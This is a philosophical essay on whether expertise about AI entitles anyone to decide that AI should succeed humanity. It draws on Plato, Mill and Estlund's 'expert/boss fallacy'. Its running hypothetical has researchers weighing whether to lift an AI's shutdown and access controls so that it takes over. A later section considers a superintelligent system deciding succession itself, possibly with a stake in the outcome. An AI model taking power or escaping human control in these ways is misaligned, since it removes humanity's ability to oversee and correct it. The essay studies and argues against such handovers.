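# Does knowing the most about AI give anyone the right to decide whether AI succeeds humanity?

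## The question and the terms it needs

AI succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems, either as the beings who exist in the future or as those who steer it. Many people who study AI regard it as a danger to prevent. Successionists hold that it would be good, or that people should welcome it. A political disagreement about who should decide underlies this moral one. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems well, and if humanity has any choice about succession, somebody will have to make it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether those who know best have a right to rule. Succession raises the same issue on a larger scale: does knowing the most about AI give anyone the right to decide whether AI succeeds humanity?

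Suppose a dozen researchers at an AI lab have built a system that they understand better than anyone else does. After two years of testing and much argument, they sincerely believe that it reasons better than people do, treats others better, and would make better use of the next million years than humanity could. They also control the passwords, the shutdown switch, and the limits on what the system can reach over the internet. They are discussing whether to lift these controls and let it take over. Nobody outside the lab knows enough to check their reasoning, and they expect that the public would vote against them for what they regard as bad reasons.

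The case assumes that these researchers are neither fools nor seeking power for themselves, since either fault would make them easy to condemn. They are a small group that may well be right, but nobody has consulted the very large number of people outside it.

### Forms of succession

Extinction is the most complete form of succession. Humans die out, either because AI systems kill them or because they stop having children, and the systems remain. Some people accept this outcome. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher from a major AI company who told its reporter at a New York symposium in September 2025 that he was fine with it "on the cosmic level". He reasoned that because AI systems learn from human text, the human spirit would in some sense go on.

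Humans could also lose control while staying alive and comfortable. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, explains how in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he wrote in his own name for Hyperdimensional. He starts with a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories, all better than people could. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. Competition pushes other companies to do the same. Once this happens across the economy, markets may respond to the demands of machines as much as to those of people, and public institutions may hand over control as the companies did. This could happen without any machine rebelling or any owner wanting it, even if each decision to delegate was sensible on its own.

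In a voluntary handover, people deliberately give control to AI systems. This became a public dispute in November 2026, when Mills (2026) published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed sources, the article reported that some staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to systems far more intelligent than people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He also rejected the idea of a laboratory seizing power and giving it to an AI, which is close to what the dozen researchers have in mind.

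People can delegate some tasks to machines without taking a step toward a handover. Amodei separates AI that governs people from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug, and he describes his view of the latter as mixed. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly difficult to separate. Ball's scenario suggests why, since enough automated tasks together amount to control. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a hostile commentary on Amodei's post, instead distinguishes individuals who choose to hand over specific decisions from a tiny group of technologists who choose for everyone, permanently. This second distinction matters more here. A patient who lets a machine operate on her gives up a good deal of control, but she has the right to do so.

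The forms overlap, since either a slow loss of control or a deliberate handover could lead to extinction. For the question of who may decide, how succession happens matters at least as much as the result. In Ball's scenario, nobody decides on succession. People make decisions about contracts and factories, and it is hard to say afterwards whose permission was missing. A handover is a decision made by identifiable people, and the dozen researchers would be making it for everyone else.

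### Who has welcomed it, and why

The idea is older than the present industry. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and denied that this would be oblivion. In his mid-1990s talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that robots would surpass humans in mind and body in about fifty years. He welcomed this because he saw the machines as our kin. In his later book *Robot*, as quoted by the bookseller Blackwell's, he wrote that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, and so "can be viewed as children of our minds". His argument depends heavily on the machines sharing our values, so anyone relying on it would need to know something about what the machines value.

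Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on systems that learn by trial and error. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he takes what he calls the point of view of the universe and counts four great stages, in which dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he argues, whereas designers understand what they build and so can change it in new ways and at new speeds. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting the fourth stage, and in the abstract of his February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he also recommends courage and a sense of adventure.

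Sutton's critics quote harsher statements. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he has said that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. But he acknowledged to Patel that succession could turn out badly, and said it was up to people whether to see the machines as offspring or as strangers.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has gathered a group around the idea of a "worthy successor". He runs symposia and a podcast series about posthuman intelligences that, as he says in *Richard Ngo*, "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". According to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he considers an intelligence worthy if its power and wisdom would make you "gladly prefer" to leave the future of life in its hands instead of humanity's. He bases his case on the value of consciousness rather than on kinship or cosmic history.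 He told the New York symposium, Vox reports, that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame, which some other torch might carry much further. His argument therefore requires the successor to be conscious as well as intelligent.

Vox also mentions Larry Page and Guillaume Verdon. Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

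It is unclear how many people hold this view. Vox calls it highly influential and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event. But not everyone there agreed with it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that AI should be a tool. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people close to the technology because they feel a strain between building AI and fearing it, and look for a story in which their work is heroic and the future is good. Successionism is one such story, though in Kulveit's judgement a less common one. If he is right, that is a reason to be careful about taking builders' word for the view, though it doesn't make the view false.

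### Good, inevitable, and permitted

People in this debate often conflate the claims that succession would be good, that it is inevitable, and that a given person or group has the right to decide whether it happens.

Sutton's case for inevitability has four steps. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They will not stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. The last step does most of the work, and in the interview Sutton asserts it more than he argues for it. But suppose all four are true. Succession could still be a disaster, and Ball says as much about the people around him: some who expect humans to lose their primacy think this a good future, while others are merely resigned to it. (Ball himself rejects both the outcome and the resignation.)

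Even if AI succession were inevitable, that would not give anyone permission to bring it about. Everyone will die, but that does not permit anyone to hasten a death. Sutton told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to arrange if, as he claims in the first step of his argument, nobody speaks for humanity, because then nobody can volunteer on its behalf.

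Whether succession would be good is also a separate question from who may choose it. The dozen researchers might be entirely correct about their system and still lack the right to install it. A body that does have the right to decide may decide badly. The political philosopher David Estlund (2007) holds in *Democratic Authority* that a tax law that charges a citizen more than is just can still bind her, within limits, if it came out of a properly functioning democratic process.

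The dispute over expertise concerns only the right to decide, so we can assume for the sake of argument that succession would be good, that it will happen eventually anyway, and that the researchers know both of these things. These assumptions still leave open whether the researchers may go ahead.

### Authority, legitimacy and what the researchers might do

Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to put others under a duty by commanding them. Legitimacy means that the process that produced the commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. If a state orders you to pay a tax and you are no more obliged to pay than before, the state lacks authority in that matter. If jailing you for not paying is wrong, the state acts illegitimately by doing so. A state can lack both authority and legitimacy and still be enormously powerful. Estlund compares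 power itself to a knife, which people can use rightly or wrongly.

These terms help distinguish the researchers' options. One option is to advise. They could publish their tests, brief governments and argue in public that humanity should step aside. Listeners have good reason to take the researchers seriously, because the researchers know more, but anyone may refuse their advice, so giving it requires no authority.

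The researchers might instead command power companies, banks and armies to take orders from the system from now on. Suppose an engineer at one of the power companies thinks this is madness. If the researchers have authority, their command gives her a new duty to comply; otherwise, it is only strong advice.

They might also enforce the order by locking the engineer out of the control room when she refuses. This raises the question of legitimacy most directly. On Estlund's definition, whether they may enforce the order depends on the process behind it, here a conversation among twelve colleagues, and not on whether the order was wise.

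Finally, they might impose the outcome without giving anyone an order to obey or disobey. They enter the passwords and lift the controls. By the end of the week the system runs the power grid and the banks, and the rest of humanity lives under an arrangement that twelve people chose.

This last course is the one the researchers were discussing. Estlund's two definitions, read strictly, do not cover it, since both are about commands. But power over other people needs a justification whether or not it is exercised through commands. If a man floods a valley without ordering anyone to leave, the people who lived there have at least as strong a complaint as if he had given the order, because they could have disobeyed that. A successionist therefore could not avoid the need for a justification by arguing that the researchers claim no authority over anyone. Commands would probably follow soon anyway,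 since a system that runs the courts and the police will tell people what to do, and somebody will have to explain why they should do it.

The researchers would offer their expertise as their justification. An expert, for this purpose, is someone who judges a given matter more reliably than the others concerned. The matter has to be specified, because someone who knows exactly how a system works may predict its behaviour better than anybody, yet be no better than a nurse or a farmer at judging whether a world without people would be a loss. In the case as described, the researchers have both kinds of knowledge, which is a generous assumption.

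Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. The word also covers milder schemes that give people more political power because they know more, for instance by granting them extra votes. Twelve people who settled the future of the species on the grounds that their judgement was superior would be practising epistocracy in the full sense, even if only for one decision. Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer their authority from their expertise. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy but admits that the inference is tempting, and there are serious arguments for it.

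## The argument that those who know best should decide

### Physicians and pilots

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) summarizes Plato's classic argument for rule by those who know. Plato thought that there are true answers about how to run a state, but that they are hard to find, and most people neither have the necessary wisdom nor can acquire it. Worse, he thought, most people will follow skilled manipulators who have no insight into the good. He concluded that political authority belongs to philosophers.

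Much of the argument compares ruling with other skilled work. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a sick man, rich or poor, must go to the physician, and that anyone who wants to be governed must go to the person who is able to govern. He says that a pilot does not beg the sailors to let him command. Mutinous sailors will call the true pilot a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing, because they have never seriously considered that command might go with skill in steering.

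The medical comparison is also an argument against voting. Estlund concedes at the start of his book that it would be stupid to vote on a patient's treatment when the patient's life is at stake, since most people know too little to choose well and a few know enough. Political decisions also have high stakes, and the stakes of succession are higher than those of any medical decision.

But a patient can usually refuse treatment. Estlund's reply to the comparison is that a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, and only secondarily, if at all, from her skill. In Plato's *Statesman* (in the 1925 translation), by contrast, the Stranger who leads the discussion says that we call people physicians whether they cure us with our consent or against our will, so long as they act with knowledge and for the good of our health. He says the same of rulers. He thinks very few people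 could qualify, since a city of a thousand men could not produce even fifty first-rate draughts players, and ruling is much harder. But those few would need neither their subjects' consent nor laws. He compares laws to the written instructions a physician leaves for his patients while he is away. If the physician comes home early and finds that conditions have changed, the Stranger thinks it would be ridiculous to hold him to those instructions.

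The Stranger then considers the popular view that anyone who has something better than the old laws must first persuade the state. He says that if a physician goes against the written rules and forces a patient to do what is better, the patient cannot complain of unscientific treatment. In the same way, he says, people cannot complain of unjust treatment if a ruler forces them to do what is juster and nobler than what they did before.

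The dozen researchers could adopt this argument with few changes. Existing laws predate their system, just as the physician's notes predate his return, and the researchers expect to lose a vote for bad reasons. But the claim about rulers is much stronger than the claim about physicians. Although the patient can't call the treatment bad medicine, she can still say that nobody had the right to force it on her, which is not a medical complaint. Plato can dismiss the same complaint against a ruler only by treating justice as the ruler's product, as health is the physician's, so that a ruler who makes people more just cannot wrong them by the way he does it. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted rule by experts, so everyone else will need a further argument.

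### Extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that nearly everyone should have a vote and the better educated should have more than one. He feared that an electorate made up mostly of manual labourers would understand too little about politics and would legislate for its own class. His main argument is more general. Suppose two people have a joint interest in some business and disagree about it, and one is wiser than the other. If the matter concerned only one of them, that person could follow his own opinion, however foolish. But it concerns both, so one of them has to give way, and Mill asks whether it would be more unjust for the wiser person to yield or for the less wise person to do so.

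The epistocrat has a much stronger case on AI succession than on medical decisions. A patient can refuse surgery because it is her body, but the future of the species is a joint concern. If the researchers leave the decision to the public, the public will also decide the researchers' future, and we are assuming that the public has worse judgment. Equal votes would still impose a decision on some people who reject it, whatever the outcome, and the epistocrat can ask why the wiser should be the ones who lose.

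Mill nevertheless stopped well short of what the researchers have in mind, because under his scheme everyone's opinion counts for something. He thought that people rightly feel insulted when they have no voice at all in their own concerns, but that only a fool takes offence when someone else's opinion is given more weight. He wanted to award the extra votes for education, which the state would ideally test by examination. Where no good examination existed, he would accept a university degree or success in a skilled occupation. He accepted wealth only as a temporary test, and he insisted that even the poorest person in the country should be able to earn the extra votes by examination. He also held that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote the rest of the community combined.

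Mill set this limit because people with supreme power, who no longer need to persuade anyone, stop listening. The best position, he wrote, belongs to those "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Twelve people who hold the passwords and can act without anyone's agreement have far more power than that.

Mill also objected to equal voting because citizens learn from their institutions, and he thought equal votes would teach them that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. This objection was separate from any concern about the quality of decisions. He would have kept extra votes for the educated even if he had been certain that equal suffrage would fulfill his best hopes for it. His argument has little bearing on succession, because a decision that ends human self-government leaves no later citizens to learn from the voting system.

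### The argument in three premises

Estlund boils the case for epistocracy down to three premises, which Lippert-Rasmussen sets out together with their conclusion. Restated for AI succession, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some answers to the question whether AI should succeed humanity are better than others, and what makes them better is not that a vote or some other procedure produced them.
2. A small group of people knows better than everyone else which answers these are.
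3. If a small group knows this better than everyone else, that group should have authority over the others in the matter.
4. Therefore, that group should have the authority to decide whether AI succeeds humanity.

The argument appears to be valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. It also assumes that the people who know what is right will do it, as the twelve researchers would. Estlund and Lippert-Rasmussen make this assumption deliberately. The danger that power corrupts is a serious practical objection to any epistocracy, but they want to know whether there are others.

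Opponents of succession weaken their own case if they reject the first premise, as many people would, on the grounds that values are a matter of opinion. If no answer is better than any other, the researchers make no mistake when they lift the controls, and the engineer who tries to stop them has only a preference to support her. The premise also assumes very little metaphysics. Estlund uses "true" in a minimal sense, in which it is true that discrimination is unjust if discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that replacing humanity would be wrong therefore already accepts that there is a truth about whether it would be wrong.

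Estlund argues that if fairness were all we wanted from a collective decision, we could flip a coin and save the expense of elections. Everyone would have an equal chance of changing the result, because nobody could change it. Few people would accept a coin toss on the future of the species. They want the decision to be based on reasons, which commits them to thinking that some reasons are better than others.

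The second premise requires knowledge of both AI and value. The experts would have to know what the system will do once nobody can correct it, which is harder than knowing how it behaves in tests. If they share Faggella's view, they must also know whether the system is conscious, and if they share Moravec's, whether it has our values and will keep them. To judge whether succession would be better or worse than human control, they also need to forecast what humanity would do with the future if it kept control. Expertise in computing helps little with that forecast, which is largely about history and politics.

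To judge the values at stake, they would have to know which features make a successor worth having, how much is lost if humans die out or live on without control, and how large a risk of error is worth taking for a better future. Technical knowledge of AI includes none of this, so the second premise might be true of a group with no AI researchers.

Even so, the premise is hard to deny. It doesn't claim that anyone is infallible, and Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Estlund that moral equality does not refute it. People who deserve equal respect can still differ in how well they judge. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that someone who has studied the matter carefully for twenty years is no better placed to judge it than someone who heard of it this morning. Estlund accepts that some people know better and objects to the third premise instead.

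That premise has a weaker and a stronger form. *Making truth safe for democracy*, an earlier essay by Estlund, gives the weaker form, in which political knowledge is "a strong moral reason" for holding power but other moral considerations might count against it. The numbered argument above uses the stronger form, which says without qualification that the knowers should have authority. The weaker form is very plausible. If all you knew about two people on a ship was that one of them could steer, you would have good reason to put her at the wheel. But the weaker form does not establish the researchers' conclusion, because it leaves room for opposing reasons, such as the fact that the researchers have asked nobody.

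An epistocrat can try to close this gap by pointing to the stakes. The more harm a wrong decision would do, the harder it is to see how a concern about who decides could justify risking it. This is probably the researchers' best argument, and it can also appeal to people who oppose succession. Suppose the public is about to vote for a handover because the system is charming on television, and twelve researchers know that it will let people starve. Many opponents of succession would want those twelve to have the power to stop the handover. If superior knowledge justifies overruling the public in that case, an opponent has to explain why it doesn't when the knowledge favours succession.

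Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the group that knows best collectively need not be made up of the individuals who know best. People who know less on their own may be better at listening to one another and learning, and the best group might even include none of the top individuals. This matters for the third premise because the natural reason to accept it is that authority should go wherever it will produce the best decisions, and therefore to the group that knows best collectively. (One could also hold that the wise have earned a right to power, but he finds this less attractive.) The case for the twelve therefore depends on an empirical assumption about how well they decide together, and biases they share could undo the advantage of their knowledge.

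The political philosopher Jason Brennan also argues for epistocracy, but without the third premise. He starts from the incompetence of some deciders instead of the superiority of others. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* states this idea as a reason not to grant incompetent people authority over anyone.

### Milder forms

The twelve researchers are an extreme case. Estlund describes epistocracy as an authoritarian form of elite rule. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this seriously misleading because there are many possible arrangements between a tiny ruling elite and perfectly equal power, and he describes three of them.

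Power could vary by issue. His example is a referendum in which judges' votes count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes on education. For succession, an expert panel could have authority over a narrow technical matter, such as whether a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour without controls. Other people would decide whether humanity should give way to any system at all. This would avoid treating knowledge of AI as knowledge of what is valuable.

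Who holds power could also change over time. Nearly everyone accepts that adults should have authority over children until they grow up, and Lippert-Rasmussen points out that most people are to this extent already moderate epistocrats. A panel might likewise hold authority over advanced AI for ten years, while schools and the press caught up with the technology, and then return it to the voters.

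Finally, a community could exclude the small group that knows least and give everyone else an equal vote. A community may judge better without its Nazis, even if no elite stands out as wiser than the rest. A vote on AI succession might be open to anyone who can pass a test of basic facts about what AI systems do. Most people could presumably pass with some preparation, so the decision would be far from rule by a small elite.

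A weighted vote on succession is difficult to design because AI specialists would be a tiny share of the voters. Suppose that five billion adults vote and ten thousand AI specialists receive a hundred votes each. The specialists then cast a million votes, about 0.02 per cent of the total, which would matter only in a near tie. With 250,000 votes each, they would hold a third of the total. That would respect Mill's rule that the privileged must not outweigh everyone else, but he also required that the general conscience be able to understand and accept the differences in weight, and it is hard to imagine people accepting one this large. Giving extra votes to all university graduates would avoid such enormous weights, but the extra votes would then have very little to do with knowledge of AI.

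An expert veto looks more promising. The public would decide, but a handover would also require the consent of a panel that understood the system. The panel could prevent succession but not impose it, so the researchers who knew that the system would let people starve could stop the vote from taking effect, while the twelve who wanted to lift the controls would gain no power to do so. A veto still lets a few people block a majority, and a public that wanted succession for good reasons might object. But a refusal leaves people living under arrangements they already know, and a later panel can reverse it. Letting experts overrule a public refusal would give them the power that the twelve want.

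The milder forms are mild partly because they leave other decisions to be made. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that power can vary by issue or by age and still be equal overall. A teacher who counts for less on sentencing counts for more on schools, and a child will count for more when she is older. Succession may settle all other decisions at once, leaving the person who counted for less with no later issue on which to count for more. Giving an expert panel authority for ten years is modest only if the panel cannot use those years to end human control for good.

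### What people in AI have said about who should decide

Successionists have said much more about whether AI should replace us than about who may decide. Sutton's remark that change should be voluntary counts against deciding for others. Faggella's test of a worthy successor appeals to his listener's judgment, but it leaves open what should happen if most listeners would rather have no successor. The Anthropic staff in Mills's report and the researcher who spoke to Vox gave their views of the outcome. None of these statements amounts to a claim that those who understand AI best may therefore decide. A few public remarks cannot show how common that claim is inside AI laboratories, where people who believed it would have reasons to keep quiet.

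Fortune (2025) reports that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He did not claim that his knowledge of the technology gave him the right to decide. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about the future of AI, and he called for regulation. They were discussing that future in general, so his answer does not show whom he would want to decide on succession.

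*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) mentions prominent researchers who argue that nobody may develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without humanity's explicit consent. This is awkward for someone who wants to defer to AI experts, since some of them would tell him to ask everyone else. He can answer that knowing about AI doesn't make anybody an authority on who should hold power. That seems right, but it also weakens the case for letting the same experts settle whether it would be good for AI to succeed humanity.

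Conduct is harder to interpret than speech. Amodei was uncomfortable with decisions that a few companies are already making, and a company that trains a more capable system and chooses its limits does settle matters for people it has not consulted. But its managers may not believe that their expertise entitles them to do so. They may instead appeal to the law, their property rights, or the likelihood that a competitor would build the system anyway. In Ball's scenario, the owners who stop supervising their machines claim only the right to run their own companies. A laboratory would be relying on the epistocratic claim if it went ahead with a handover that it knew the public rejected, and its only defence was that it understood the matter better. The twelve researchers would be in that position, but they are hypothetical.

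### An AI that knows more than its makers

The twelve believe that their system reasons better than people do. If it also reasons better about succession, they are no longer the ones who know best, and under the third premise the system should have the authority. Rost calls a superintelligent ruler the epistocratic argument "carried to its logical extreme", and none of the argument's premises rules one out. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that the group with the best collective knowledge might come partly or wholly from outside the community it would rule, because what matters is the quality of the decisions. He is writing about groups of people, but his reason applies equally well to a machine.

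The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that rule by the wise would require more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group of people has shown. This old practical objection is also weaker when the proposed ruler is a superintelligent system, which, as Rost notes, might appear to have the required knowledge that humans lack.

This makes the researchers' own claim look unstable. They want to hand over control because the system is wiser than any human. If it is also wiser about succession, they should ask it what to do and obey, and their own opinion no longer matters. Otherwise, they have to explain why it should be trusted with everything else. And an AI that decides whether AI succeeds humanity is already steering the future, since humans would stay in charge only if it let them.

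An epistocrat might accept this result. If a good physician should make way for a better one, it seems arbitrary to make an exception when the better one is a machine, and an epistocrat who abandons the principle only when his own group would lose power looks self-serving. The result may also be less alarming than it sounds. A system that really knew best would know if succeeding humanity were a mistake, and the argument assumes that rulers act on what they know, so the system would then refuse to do it.

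But that assumption was made to keep a philosophical question simple, and here the argument depends mostly on it. The system may have a stake in one of the answers. Estlund lists the temptation to favour oneself, and the self-deception that hides it, among the things that lead human rulers astray, and nobody can assume that a machine would be free of all similar faults. Checking would also be difficult. Rost argues that people could judge such a ruler only by some measure of its performance, and that the ruler might be the only one able to tell whether the measure captured what they cared about. Anyone who accepts the argument must also accept that if a more knowledgeable system appears next year, authority passes to that one, which may reverse the earlier decision if it is still reversible.

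The other reply is that authority requires only sufficient knowledge. A competent surgeon does not lose her right to operate because a better surgeon works across town. On this view, the researchers could keep their authority even after the system came to know more than they did, as long as they knew enough to decide well.

This is more reasonable, but it gives up the comparison that made the argument attractive. Mill asked why the better judgment should yield to the worse, and an epistocrat who lets the researchers overrule a system that knows more than they do accepts that this can be acceptable. A threshold also admits everyone who reaches it. The researchers and the AI would qualify, and so might the researchers' rivals at other laboratories, their critics in the universities, and an assembly of ordinary citizens after a year of hearings. Since knowing enough doesn't settle which of them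 should decide, the epistocrat needs some other ground, such as that the deciders are human, that they will have to live with the result, or that the people affected chose them. If such grounds can settle who decides among those who know enough, the twelve have to explain why the same grounds carry no weight against their own greater knowledge.

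## The reply that being right does not make anyone boss

### A debate about economists

The name "expert/boss fallacy" appears to date from 2006, when Estlund used it in a debate in Cato Unbound, an online magazine. His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, had argued that voters hold irrational beliefs about the economy because doing so does them little personal harm. Caplan concluded that society should rely less on democracy and more on markets. The two also argued over whether people who understand economics should have more votes. Estlund doubted that economists or college graduates would govern better as a group, since most political decisions are also moral ones and the educated might share traits that narrow their moral vision. Caplan pointed out that his research had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied that there might be other such traits that nobody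 had yet thought to check.

He also objected that even if the economists do know best, it doesn't follow that they should have more votes. He wrote that this was like saying "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." His reply was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Caplan responded that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in a follow-up post, *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound), and added that he had not meant his question rhetorically, because some people are legitimate bosses and can say why. He rejected only the answer "because I know best", whether it came from economists, the Pope or his own mother, even if they did know best.

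Estlund introduced the name with "as I call it", so he evidently thought of it as his own. He had already used the reasoning behind it in his 2003 essay *Why Not Epistocracy*, where he objected to extra votes for the educated because reasonable people could doubt their superior wisdom. He used the pope as an example there too, but not the phrase. The idea that expertise earns only a hearing is older still. Mikhail Bakunin, the nineteenth-century Russian anarchist, wrote that he would consult the bootmaker about boots and the engineer about railways, but would let neither impose his authority on him. Bakunin needed no further principle because he wanted no rulers of any kind. Estlund thinks governments can have authority, so he needs a principle that rules out the experts without ruling out everybody. He worked one out in *Democratic Authority*, published about a year after the debate.

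### The missing premise

"I know best, so I may rule" does not follow, but an epistocrat can easily repair it by adding a premise. The argument about succession includes one as its third premise, which says that if a small group knows best, it should have authority over the others in the matter. In Cato Unbound, Estlund himself suggests that the missing premise is that whoever actually knows best what should be done may make laws accordingly and enforce them. With such a premise the argument is valid, and calling it a fallacy does not refute it. Estlund concedes in the book that when he first names the fallacy he has not yet shown that it is one, and he still has to show that the premise is false.

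Estlund tests the premise on religion. If the Catholic Church is right about God and morality, and therefore about what the laws should be, then the premise allows Catholics to rule everyone else, by force if necessary. Their right to govern a country would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. He adds that if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. Most people, including many Catholics, would deny that an atheist's duty to obey depends on whether Catholicism is true. The same objection applies to rule by economists.

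The example is effective because it concedes to the church that the atheist is mistaken and that she would live under better laws. If there is still something wrong with forcing those laws on her, the problem cannot be their content. Estlund's remark about powerful Catholics also applies to the dozen researchers, who are the only people who need to be convinced because they hold the passwords.

The religious example stipulates that the church knows which religion is true, just as the opening case stipulates that the researchers know, and the objection still holds. So an epistocrat can't dismiss the example on the grounds that nobody really knows which religion is true, whereas some people do know how AI systems behave. Juries provide a secular example. If a witness saw a man commit a crime and a properly conducted trial acquits him, she knows better than the jury, but she still may not imprison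 him herself. Estlund holds that the verdict binds other people, within limits, even when it is wrong. He thinks a trial has this force partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and spare the innocent, and that a procedure that picked its convicts at random would bind nobody. So he cares about accuracy as a feature of a public procedure, and the witness's private accuracy gives her no power over the man.

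The jury case helps the researchers in one respect. Estlund thinks that some private punishment would be permissible if there were no public system of justice. The researchers could say they are in a similar position, since nobody has set up a court to decide the future of the species. Even so, a right to punish someone who has done wrong is very different from a right to rearrange the lives of people who have done nothing wrong.

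### What a patient's consent does

Estlund replies to Plato's comparison with the physician that the right to treat a patient comes mainly from consent. Suppose a patient lets an adequate surgeon remove her gallbladder and refuses the best surgeon in the country. Only the adequate surgeon may operate. If the right to operate came from skill, the better surgeon would have the stronger claim and could act on it even if the patient refused. Skill explains why it is sensible for her to agree and why a licensing board lets a surgeon practise, but without her agreement the operation would be an assault.

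Even Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, accepts that being right does not make anyone boss. In a passage published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), he says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat but has no right to force him to eat it.

Most people have never consented to the government they live under, so if rulers needed consent, as doctors do, hardly any government would have authority. Estlund therefore does not require it, and he does not reject the researchers' plan on the ground that nobody has agreed to it. John Locke tried to avoid this result by holding that people consent when they enjoy the benefits of the state. Estlund replies that people can enjoy those benefits without realising that they are agreeing to anything, and that the point of requiring consent is to let a person decide whether to be bound. He wants a principle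 that does in politics some of what consent does in medicine. It has to require less than everyone's consent, but more than that the rulers be right.

### The acceptability requirement

The atheist's complaint against the church suggests what this principle might be. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that knowing better cannot justify coercing someone, partly because that person may not accept that you know better. This reason depends on what she believes, so it holds even if she is wrong.

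Under Estlund's acceptability requirement, nobody may exercise coercive power over another person without a justification that is acceptable to every qualified point of view. He counts a point of view as qualified unless it is crazy or vicious, though he gives no full account of where the line runs, and a qualified point of view can still be mistaken. The requirement is limited to qualified points of view because hardly anything is believed by everyone. If any doubt could defeat a justification, people who think their own race should rule the others could veto every law that treats the races as equals.

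The requirement is a necessary condition, so power that meets it may still be illegitimate for some other reason. It applies to the justification of a law, not to the law itself. People who lose a vote often have reasonable objections to the result, but Estlund thinks the law can still be legitimate if the procedure that produced it has a justification they could accept.

The requirement also covers objections that people might reasonably come to have later. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) defends this by pointing out that people change their minds. A contract can hold a car buyer to what he agreed to when he signed it, but Estlund sees no warrant for holding a middle-aged citizen to a political justification he accepted in college. A lasting policy needs a justification that would survive reasonable changes of view, and few policies would last as long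 as succession. On this view, even if the researchers persuaded every living adult, they would still have to consider what those adults might reasonably think in twenty years, when it would be too late to act on a change of mind.

Successionists who are sure they are right may find it maddening that a mistaken objection can defeat a correct case. Estlund answers this complaint by examining an argument for compulsory Bible study. The argument is that public schools ought to teach truths of the utmost importance, with the force of the state behind them, and that Christianity is such a truth, so public schools ought to teach it. Even if the claim about Christianity is true, the conclusion also depends on the claim about schools, and someone who is right about Christianity could still be wrong about when the state may use force.

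The researchers' reasoning has the same gap. Even if AI should succeed humanity, it does not follow that those who know this may bring it about regardless of what others can accept, and a love of truth is no reason to think they may. The acceptability requirement, if it is correct, is also a truth, about how people may treat one another. Estlund does not claim that the Bible example proves the requirement. The example shows only that his opponents cannot claim to be the only ones who care about truth.

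### The derivation, applied to the researchers

With the requirement in hand, the case against the researchers runs as follows:

1. There is a right answer to the question whether AI should succeed humanity, and the researchers know it better than anyone else.
2. Coercive power over other people is legitimate only if it has a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
3. The researchers' justification depends on a comparison, namely that they judge this matter better than the people over whom they would have power.
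4. Some qualified points of view reject this comparison, although it is true.
5. Therefore the researchers' justification fails.
6. If they have no other justification, they may not exercise the power.

Estlund's argument does not depend on the first line. He includes it to show that he can grant it without weakening his conclusion. He calls comparisons of this kind invidious, and he thinks no ranking of citizens by political wisdom could be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He offered this claim about rankings as a conjecture in the debate with Caplan.

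The argument depends mostly on its fourth line. The engineer at the power company may doubt that two years of tests show what the system will do once nobody can switch it off. She may suspect that people who have spent years on a machine are biased in its favor. Or she may think that they understand the machine perfectly but know no more than she does about what people would lose if human government ended. In the case as described, all her doubts are mistaken. But none of them is crazy or vicious, and the researchers cannot dispel them, because nobody outside the lab can check their reasoning.

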